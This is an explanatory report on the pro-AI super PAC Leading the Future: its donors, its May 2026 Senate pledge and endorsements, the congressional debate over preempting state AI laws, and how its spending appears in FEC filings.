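# Leading the Future's Senate spending and House endorsements in May 2026

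## What Leading the Future is and what it announced in May 2026

Leading the Future is an American political group that spends money on elections, mostly to help candidates friendly to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry and sometimes to defeat the industry's critics. Nearly all of its money comes from four people: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; his wife, Anna Brockman; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. The group wants Congress to pass a single federal AI law that would override state AI laws, which is known as preemption.

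In May 2026, ahead of the November congressional elections, Leading the Future pledged $2 million to Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma and endorsed ten more House Republicans. It also endorsed three Democrats, including Val Hoyle of Oregon, who distanced herself from its support and then softened her position. The amount the group later reported spending may differ from the amount it pledged.

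### Super PACs and the way parties choose candidates

Leading the Future is a super PAC. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, raises money for elections under tight limits on what it can take from each donor and give to each candidate. A super PAC can accept any amount from a person, company or trade union and spend any amount on advertising for or against a candidate. However, it may not give money to campaigns or coordinate with them, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?*, a profile of a different group. ArcaMax traces unlimited spending to Citizens United, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, and reports that the AI groups outspent the candidates they supported in some 2026 races.

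This kind of advertising is legally called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must report theirs to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports, so anyone can look up how much a group spent and on whom.

Leading the Future may buy a month of television advertising that praises a Senate candidate, but it may not give her money or coordinate the script with her staff. She cannot refuse the help because the group does not need her permission, but she can say publicly that she does not want it. A month before the May announcements, in The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026), the watchdog and 13 other organisations urged Democratic members of Congress, including Josh Gottheimer and Suhas Subramanyam, to disavow the group's endorsement. They objected to the group's connections with the Trump administration and to preemption, which they said would override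 state laws that protect children from dangerous AI products.

Most of Leading the Future's activity in May concerned primaries. In the United States, ordinary voters choose a party's candidates in primary elections, held months before the general election in November. Where one party always wins the seat, the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants a friendly member has to spend before the primary. In Georgia, for example, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million helping two Republicans, Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston, through their House primaries. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) described both seats as safely Republican.

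Some states require the winner of a primary to take more than half the vote. If nobody does, the top two candidates meet in a runoff a few weeks later. Louisiana had a runoff in 2026. Its sitting Republican senator, Bill Cassidy, whom President Donald Trump wanted to unseat, came third in the primary on 16 May, and Fox News (2026) reported that Representative Julia Letlow and the state treasurer, John Fleming, would face each other on 27 June. California and Washington state hold top-two primaries, in which candidates of all parties appear on one ballot and the two with the most votes go on to November, even if both belong to the same party.

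### The donors, the strategists and the committees

The group launched in August 2025 and said it had more than $100 million in commitments. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a reprint of the launch announcement, lists as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group planned to operate first in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

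The funding is more concentrated than that list suggests. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile built on campaign finance records, shows that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in September 2025, recorded under their own names rather than OpenAI's. The next largest gift from a named individual was Conway's, at $500,000.

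Two strategists run the group, Josh Vlasto from Democratic politics and Zac Moffatt from Republican politics. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress, and earlier ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign.

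Leading the Future is the lead committee in a network of five organisations. It passes money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which deals with Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An ad has to name the committee that paid for it, so a Democratic voter in Illinois sees the name Think Big and a Republican in Louisiana sees American Mission. Viewers can't tell from either name that the same donors are also helping the other party. The fourth organisation, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs issue campaigns and need not disclose its donors. The fifth, Building the Future, is a super PAC for candidates who support data centres. It began advertising only in mid-October 2026 and played no part in the events of May.

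### A method from the crypto industry

Vlasto is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, supporting crypto-friendly candidates of both parties, according to a CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. In *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) credits Fairshake with a role in unseating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and crypto sceptic, and notes that it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her Senate primary in California.

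Leading the Future copied the method of raising a very large sum from a few people in one industry, supporting friendly candidates in both parties, and occasionally spending heavily against a single opponent. In 2026 that opponent was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Citation Needed puts the network's spending against Bores at $8.2 million, or 22 per cent of everything it spent on candidates.

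Molly White, the researcher behind Citation Needed and a critic of the technology industry, thinks the seat was never the main point. She told NPR that one junior member of the House would have had little influence on AI law, and that the spending was "about sending a message to other candidates" who might favour stricter rules (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026). The result in June fits that reading fairly well. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same state law and whom the industry had largely left alone. If the aim was to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress, the $8.2 million achieved very little. It may have been more effective as a warning to other legislators, though that is much harder to measure. Vlasto and Moffatt describe their purpose as building a coalition in both parties.

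It is unclear whether the crypto method suits AI. Bores argues that AI, unlike crypto, affects nearly everyone and so motivates voters as well as donors. Polls from that spring give his argument some support. In a Fox News survey, 56 per cent of voters said that AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21 per cent said that it helps. Leading the Future's own poll of 1,000 registered voters was more favourable, with 52 per cent expecting AI to have a positive impact and 36 per cent a negative one. The questions differ, so both results can be right, but Fox News has less at stake in the answer than Leading the Future.

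Leading the Future's rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Its biggest known backer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, lead the network. Its central body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that opposes federal attempts to freeze state AI laws unless adequate federal safeguards come with them. Its super PACs include Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy, which spent $13 million supporting Bores. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that Anthropic's contributions had reached $40 million by August, half of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised. Both networks have supported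 Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help elect him, and Public First ran ads praising his apparent opposition to preemption.

### The events of May 2026

By the start of May, the network had spent money on primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. In early April it had pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running for the House in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026).

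- **8 May.** Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats with primaries ahead of them: Val Hoyle of Oregon, Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Ritchie Torres of New York. All three had said that AI needs regulation, as Axios' *Scoop* pointed out.
- **About 13 May.** News emerged that Hoyle had distanced herself from the group's support and had then softened her position.
- **16 May.** Senator Cassidy lost the Republican primary in Louisiana. Letlow, whom Leading the Future would shortly back, went through to the runoff.
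- **19 May.** Georgia, Kentucky and Oregon held primaries. Gaines and Kingston won in Georgia, Representative Andy Barr won the Republican nomination for the Senate in Kentucky, and Hoyle won in Oregon, all with the group's support.
- **20 May.** The group endorsed sixteen state legislators.
- **22 May.** It endorsed ten more House Republicans. Axios reported on the same day that it would go on spending for Barr until November, as part of an announced $750,000.
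- **Between 20 and 26 May.** Fox News reported the $2 million pledge to the Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, together with $750,000 for House primaries in California and Washington state.

The last entry is a range because the exact day is uncertain. Fox News counted Georgia among the group's victories, so its report came after the vote on 19 May, and Miller (2026), in *Leading the Future*, summarised the pledge on 26 May.

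The endorsements of 20 May look odd at first, coming from a group that wants Congress to take over AI law from the states. They were the group's second batch. On 23 April it had endorsed 18 Republicans in eight states, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026), and had promised a list of Democrats soon. Jenkins still counted 18 Republicans in the same eight states in August, which suggests either that the sixteen candidates endorsed in May were the promised Democrats or that the count was out of date.

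The group has explained its interest in the states in different ways. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Jenkins that protecting the public while fostering innovation is very difficult "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". Moffatt, announcing the April list, said that states "play a critical role in getting this right". The two statements are compatible because the states will keep writing their own laws until Congress passes one of the kind the group wants, and allies in the state capitols are useful in the meantime. The April list included Daniel Perez and Matt Hall, the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses of representatives, and a speaker has a large say in which bills come to a vote.

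The group said it would immediately spend $1.5 million of the $2 million for Senate races. It had little time, since Montana's primary was on 2 June, at most 13 days after the Fox News report, Oklahoma's was on 16 June, and Louisiana's runoff was on 27 June.

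## The federal AI law the group wants

Leading the Future wants a single federal AI law, which could take several forms. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let any state add stricter rules, but companies would then still face different rules in different states, which the group wants to end. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto describes the goal as a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI".

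The effect of such a framework depends heavily on what Congress puts in it, as the example of New York's RAISE Act shows.

### What would happen to the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models, which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. From 1 January 2027, these companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill a large number of people. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about any serious safety incident within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are very similar, but the Illinois law also requires independent audits.

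In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If the moratorium had become law, New York could not have enforced the RAISE Act until 2035, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. No state could have fined OpenAI if it stopped publishing safety plans.

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would also stop New York from enforcing its law, but it would put similar federal requirements in place. The draft bars states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this clause could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

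The New York law gives a company three days to report a serious safety incident after discovering it. The draft would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the company would report to a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds the draft stricter than the New York law in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would require large developers to hire licensed outside auditors, which New York does not. However, its definition of an incident leaves out cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, and the draft drops New York's requirement that developers file ownership details with the state. The draft's ban on state laws would lapse after three years.

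"Preemption" can mean removing New York's rules without replacing them, or substituting federal rules that are stricter in some ways. Much of the argument in Congress has been about which of these is being proposed.

### The attempts in 2025 and early 2026

The Senate has been the main obstacle, partly because of its rules. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. This lets 41 senators block a bill that the majority supports. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so they needed at least seven votes from outside their party.

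Supporters of the moratorium tried to get round this by putting it in that year's budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, if everything in them concerns federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws has no obvious connection with either, so its Senate supporters, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied it to federal grants for broadband. They also negotiated a shorter, five-year version. That compromise collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

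The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had failed. But the moratorium's supporters needed only a simple majority and could not get one. Several Republicans did not want to override their own states' laws, so the 60-vote rule was not the only problem.

Cruz tried again in September with a plan that could preempt state regulations. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes the plan as a "light-touch" approach. It came with a draft bill for a regulatory "sandbox", which would let companies test products under relaxed rules. Late in the year, House Republican leaders and President Trump pushed to add preemption to the defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year and few members want to vote against it, which makes it useful for passing measures that would struggle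 alone. Members of both parties objected, and the final bill left preemption out.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were passing more AI laws six months later, on subjects such as chatbots used by children and AI used by employers. State legislators had become more cautious, but this was because governors had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias in their systems.

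The order also asked officials to draft a proposal for Congress, and the White House published one in March 2026. It urged Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to The Texas Tribune. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and could decide where data centres go and how their own police and schools use AI. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The RAISE Act is a state law that regulates AI development.

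### From May to December 2026

When Leading the Future made its Senate pledge in May 2026, the idea it was supporting had the president's backing, but no bill had enough votes. Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the subject, did not claim that the votes were there. "We'll see where the votes are in Congress," he said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Axios reported that the group was looking for allies in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

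Republicans already held the seats the group chose in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, so replacing one Republican with a friendlier one would not supply any of the missing Democratic votes. It might make Republican support more reliable, which the experience of 2025 suggests would help.

The Obernolte and Trahan draft appeared about two weeks after the group endorsed its ten House Republicans. It was one of the first serious attempts to offer Democrats safety rules in exchange for preemption, and it ran into trouble in both parties. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said that a bill needed real consensus. He promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to the Miami Herald. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, preferred to leave the subject to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides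 Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as split between members who wanted a compromise and members who wanted sweeping regulation.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It keeps the independent audits, the incident reports and the three-year override of state laws on AI development. In the Senate, Cruz was working on a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought this Senate bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

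In 2025, Congress considered a "light touch" approach that would preempt state AI laws with no safety rules attached. By September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill much stricter than any of the state laws it would replace. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would override state AI laws, let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, and place a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

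None of this produced a law before the election. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to advance. By the end of September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

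In early December 2026, Congress still had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act and every other unpassed bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set AI guardrails quickly. Democrats will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

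### The arguments over a single national rule

The industry's main complaint is that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). For the largest developers, though, state rules do not yet differ much. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same documents, and a company that faces a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another can comply with both by always meeting the shorter one.

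The complaint is more convincing for small companies. California's AB 2013, for example, requires AI developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) objected that start-ups and open-source developers have to comply along with the biggest laboratories, and listed the law among those that the June draft would have overridden. A start-up that sells chatbots or hiring software in 20 states may also face rules that differ. But most of those rules govern how companies offer and use AI, and the June draft would have left such rules in place. The version of preemption that has attracted some Democrats would therefore preserve much of the patchwork where it costs small companies most.

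The line between developing AI and using it can be hard to draw. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably remain in force. If the same law required a company to train its model differently before release, a court might decide that it regulated development. Companies could spend years in litigation over which state laws still applied, even though the measure is meant to give them certainty.

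Johnson argues that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its edge over China. That may be true, but the state laws don't impose a moratorium. They require companies to publish plans and report accidents. Complying with a federal law that had the same requirements would take a developer almost as much time, so competition with China is more a reason for lighter rules than for national ones. People who make this argument usually want both.

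The constitutional argument is better. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", with consequences for foreign policy and national security. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if California requires a change in training, customers in Texas get the changed model too, although Texans have no vote in California. Defenders of state laws can reply that states have always regulated products made elsewhere and sold to their residents. That reply works well for a chatbot that talks to children but less well for the training of a frontier model, because the main dangers there are national and a federal agency has access to classified information that New York does not.

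Opponents of preemption answer that, for now, only the states are regulating AI. Members introduced hundreds of AI bills in the 2025–2026 Congress, but those that would have regulated the technology did not pass. State legislatures passed laws in the meantime. If Congress overrides those laws and then fails to agree on anything better, the public would have less protection than before. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against Leading the Future, adds that voters think by two to one that states should be able to pass their own AI laws.

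Supporters reply that this is an argument for Congress to act. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The reply holds only if the law that removes the state rules also contains the federal ones, as the FRONTIER Act does and the 2025 moratorium did not.

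The remaining worry is that the federal rules will be weak. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposes preemption if they are. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, objects to the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws. It also points out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the act would give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Institute for Law & AI thought that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

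The dispute is over the terms of preemption, and fewer people reject it outright than the campaign rhetoric suggests. Public First's Brad Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress came up with a comprehensive federal approach. Lieu said that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing", and that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill whose federal privacy standard served as a minimum. The case against preemption is very strong when Congress offers nothing in return, and weakens as the federal rules get stricter.

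### Does the group want safety standards?

Leading the Future says it wants basic safety standards, but its critics doubt this. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) repeat Hashim's earlier description of the group as aiming to spend huge sums on politicians "to discourage AI regulation".

Vlasto denied that the group was against state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act, which is the best evidence for his claim. But the group supports only the final version, and it campaigned against Alex Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers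 to weaken the bill by removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines by 90%.

The group seems to use "basic" to mean that companies should publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and pay modest fines if they don't. These requirements go further than Trump or Johnson has been willing to go, but they leave every decision about whether to release a model to the company that made it. The group gives up little by supporting the RAISE Act, since the national law it wants could override the act.

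By April the group had endorsed Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who went on to co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act and called the situation "a four-alarm fire". It evidently does not require its candidates to oppose safety rules, although the bill would give the group much of the preemption it wants. Its donors' aims also sometimes conflict. *AI lobbying is not about the rules* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's top strategist, Chris Lehane, favours working through the states, which he calls "reverse federalism", while OpenAI's president pays for a campaign to override them.

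Anthropic, Public First's largest known donor, has commercial interests too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among a small group of donors who have given more than $180 million to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. Anthropic could gain from rules it already follows but its competitors find harder to meet. That is a reason to judge both networks by the particular laws they support.

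The Senate draft would be a much harder test for Leading the Future than the RAISE Act was. It contains the national standard the group has asked for, but it would also let the federal government stop a release. That power is stronger than anything in the RAISE Act, the New York bill the group spent $8 million punishing Bores for. If the group backed such a bill, its claim to want safety standards would be far more believable.

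## How donors' money becomes campaign advertising

A dollar that Marc Andreessen gives to Leading the Future passes through at least three accounts before a voter sees an ad. Leading the Future sends it to an affiliate, either American Mission or Think Big. The affiliate pays a company that handles its advertising, and that company, or somebody it hires, pays a television station, a printer or a text-messaging service. Reports to the FEC disclose most of these payments, some within a day and others after months. The final payment is not disclosed, and a complaint to the FEC alleges that withholding it is illegal.

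### From the donors to the affiliates

The six gifts of $12.5 million from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans total $75 million, and Citation Needed records no later gifts from any of the four. Perplexity gave Leading the Future $100,000. Ron Conway gave $500,000 directly to Think Big, an affiliate, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale gave $250,000 directly to American Mission, another affiliate.

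In an election year, Leading the Future reports its donors every three months. It disclosed Andreessen and Horowitz's gifts of 11 February 2026 in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed nine weeks later on 15 April, after Texas had held its primaries. Super PACs reported less often in 2025, when there was no federal general election. The two men's first gifts, made on 22 August that year, became public more than five months later, in a filing on 30 January 2026.

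The April report also lists transfers of $5 million each to Leading the Future's two main affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, on 24 February, and $3 million on 4 March to American Mission Florida, a state committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor. Leading the Future had already given the two main affiliates $5 million each in December. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports another $10 million to each between April and June, for a total of $20 million per affiliate.

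Leading the Future buys no ads for or against candidates itself. In June 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed the group's independent expenditures as zero. Anyone who searches FEC records for candidates it has paid to support will find nothing under its name, and has to know to look for American Mission and Think Big instead.

The group spent about $352,000 on consultants, lawyers and insurance in the first quarter of 2026. Roughly four-fifths went to one company, Prusik Partners LLC, for strategy, communications, management and legal fees. Tech Oversight (2026) complains that this arrangement hides who the group's consultants are.

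### When the public finds out about an ad

The timetable is much faster once an affiliate starts advertising. The FEC's *Independent expenditures* sets out two deadlines:

- Up to the 20th day before an election, a committee that has spent $10,000 or more on a race must report within 48 hours.
- After that, until the last 24 hours before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the committee must report within 24 hours.

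In both cases the reporting deadline is counted from when the ad reaches the public, so a committee can pay for an ad weeks ahead without revealing its plans. The thresholds apply separately to each election and each office. Money spent praising a candidate counts together with money spent attacking her opponent, but primary spending does not count towards the total for the November election.

The committee lists the same expenditures again in its next periodic report, along with costs that do not need a rapid report, such as polling. By April 2026, American Mission and Think Big were filing these reports monthly. Each is due on the 20th of the following month, so a payment made on 1 March has to be public by 20 April.

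A voter can therefore learn within a day or two that a committee is spending heavily in her district, but may have to wait until after the election to learn who funded it. Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who support data centres, is an extreme case. By 1 December 2026 it had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer still listed the committee as having raised nothing, because Transformer's fundraising figures ended on 30 September, before the committee began advertising.

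### Why the totals disagree

The network's own totals are much higher than those in FEC records. In January 2026 it announced that Leading the Future, the affiliated super PACs and the nonprofit had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. Leading the Future's FEC report for the same period showed receipts of $50.3 million, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the super PACs' combined cash at $49.6 million.

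Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, may account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. If the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it should have spent $55 million, but its super PACs had spent less than $2 million outside the network by the end of 2025. Either the nonprofit spent more than $50 million in a few months, or donors had promised much of the money but not yet paid it. The second is more likely, since the group had described its original $100 million as commitments.

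By April the announced total had risen to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million since the January announcement. If all of that had been new money, the total would have reached $150 million, so the January figure probably included some of it as a pledge. Tech Oversight could not tell from the filings whether the $25 million was new.

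Some of the group's critics count the same gifts twice and so also say that it raised $125 million. In its complaint to the FEC, Campaign Legal Center (2026), which campaigns for stricter enforcement of election finance law, lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. Leading the Future's April report shows how the double counting arises. It lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, followed by two entries that attribute half of that payment to each founder. The three entries add up to $50 million, but the report's own total for the quarter is $25 million.

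*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) also gives a total of $125 million and attributes it to FEC filings. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a rival group, gives a figure of $125.5 million. Both figures match the total the double count would produce.

Transfers inside the network cause a smaller error. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future transferred it to Think Big. Subtracting the transfer leaves just under $76 million given to the network's super PACs by outside donors. This is the best available figure for money raised, although it leaves out whatever donors gave to Build American AI.

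Koltai found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, but $40 million of that went to American Mission and Think Big, which then spent it on ads. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in 243 independent expenditures. Of that, $18.8 million supported Republicans, $10.6 million supported Democrats, and $8.2 million opposed Alex Bores. These totals leave out polling, consultants, races for state office and everything the nonprofit spends.

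### How to read an American Mission filing

At 7:55 in the evening on 10 June 2026, the committee filed American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). It is two pages long and has four entries:

| Candidate | Purpose | Amount | Paid or ordered | Reached the public |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma | Media placement, text messages | $101,980.44 | 5 June | 9 June |
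| Kevin Hern, Oklahoma | Media placement, media production | $118,636.11 | 8 June | 9 June |
| Barry Moore, Alabama (runoff) | Media placement, text messages | $320,584.69 | 8 June | 9 June |
| Barry Moore, Alabama (runoff) | Media production | $9,500.00 | 5 June | 9 June |

Oklahoma's primary was on 16 June, so the 24-hour rule applied to the ads, which appeared on 9 June. The report was due by 11:59 pm on 10 June, and American Mission filed it about four hours earlier.

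An entry's purpose may be "media production," which means making an ad, or "media placement," which means buying the airtime or online space to show it. Showing ads usually costs far more than making them. The only entry for production alone is for $9,500, compared with more than $320,000 for placement and text messages. American Mission combined placement and text messages in one entry, which doesn't show how much went to each.

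Each entry also gives a running total of the committee's spending that year on the same election and office. For Hern it is $220,616.55, the sum of his two entries, so this was the first money American Mission had reported spending on that primary. For Moore it is $330,084.69, also the sum of his entries. But the total restarts for a runoff, so this figure does not rule out spending on Moore before the first vote.

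**The signature.** The treasurer, Britney Gonzalez, certifies under penalty of perjury that American Mission did not coordinate the spending with any candidate or campaign.

All four payments went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, at a numbered mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The report does not name the donors, the television stations, the company that sent the texts or the people who made the ads, and it does not include the words of the ads. To find the donors, a reader has to open American Mission's periodic reports, which show that nearly all its money came from Leading the Future, and then look up Leading the Future's own reports.

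### The complaint about the two vendors

Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint against American Mission and Think Big on 5 May 2026, shortly before that month's endorsements and pledges. By then, American Mission had spent $4.4 million, about 95 per cent of which went to Summit Ridge. Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its $6.7 million to another company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC.

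The two companies both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use addresses at Nevada mail centres. Campaign Legal Center could find no website for either company and no clients outside the network.

Lantern and Summit Ridge were only a few weeks old when the payments began, yet they were paid for a remarkably wide range of services. Think Big paid Lantern for polling, research, cable and print advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. On 29 January, for example, it paid Lantern $81,648 for mailers and $266,025 for polling. American Mission paid Summit Ridge, supposedly a media company, $2,500 for a "bank fee". Campaign Legal Center concludes that established firms did the work and that the two companies exist to keep those firms' names out of the reports.

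The law requires a committee to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but not always the people its suppliers pay. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it could report payments to its media firm without listing the firm's suppliers. This is a sensible rule for an ordinary advertising agency, which may buy time on dozens of stations. But the FEC relied on particular facts about Mondale's firm, which was separate from the campaign, shared no staff with it, negotiated with it at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

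Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern fail this test because they appear to exist only to serve the network. It cites several cases in which the FEC decided that naming the vendor was not enough. In the clearest case, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, paid for phone-bank services through his media firm and admitted doing so to hide his campaign's dealings with a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke. In another, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used a consulting firm to pass money to an Iowa state senator who was supporting her.

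The evidence against American Mission and Think Big is weaker than in those cases. Jenkins confessed, and the only principal of the firm that Bachmann's campaign used also held a post in the campaign. Campaign Legal Center relies on registration dates, mailboxes and the absence of other clients, and it concedes that the public record doesn't show whether the two companies have officers or employees of their own. Established consultants might have set them up as general contractors for one large customer. But the FEC needs only "reason to believe" that a violation occurred to open an investigation, and the matching dates and improbable range of services seem enough for that.

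The FEC may not agree. It needs four votes to open an investigation, and in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign committee. They said a committee must name the companies its suppliers pay only when the supplier is merely a conduit. Campaign Legal Center considers this a misreading of the law and was still challenging the dismissal in court when it filed the new complaint.

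The vendors' identities matter partly because of the ban on coordination. If the same firm buys advertising for a candidate and for the super PAC supporting her, it could pass information between them. Reporters and rival campaigns look for shared vendors in FEC reports, but they cannot find them if every payment goes to Summit Ridge. In Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh suggests more mundane motives for hiding vendors. Vendors may not want the public to know that they work for opponents of AI regulation, and politicians pressure them to serve only one party.

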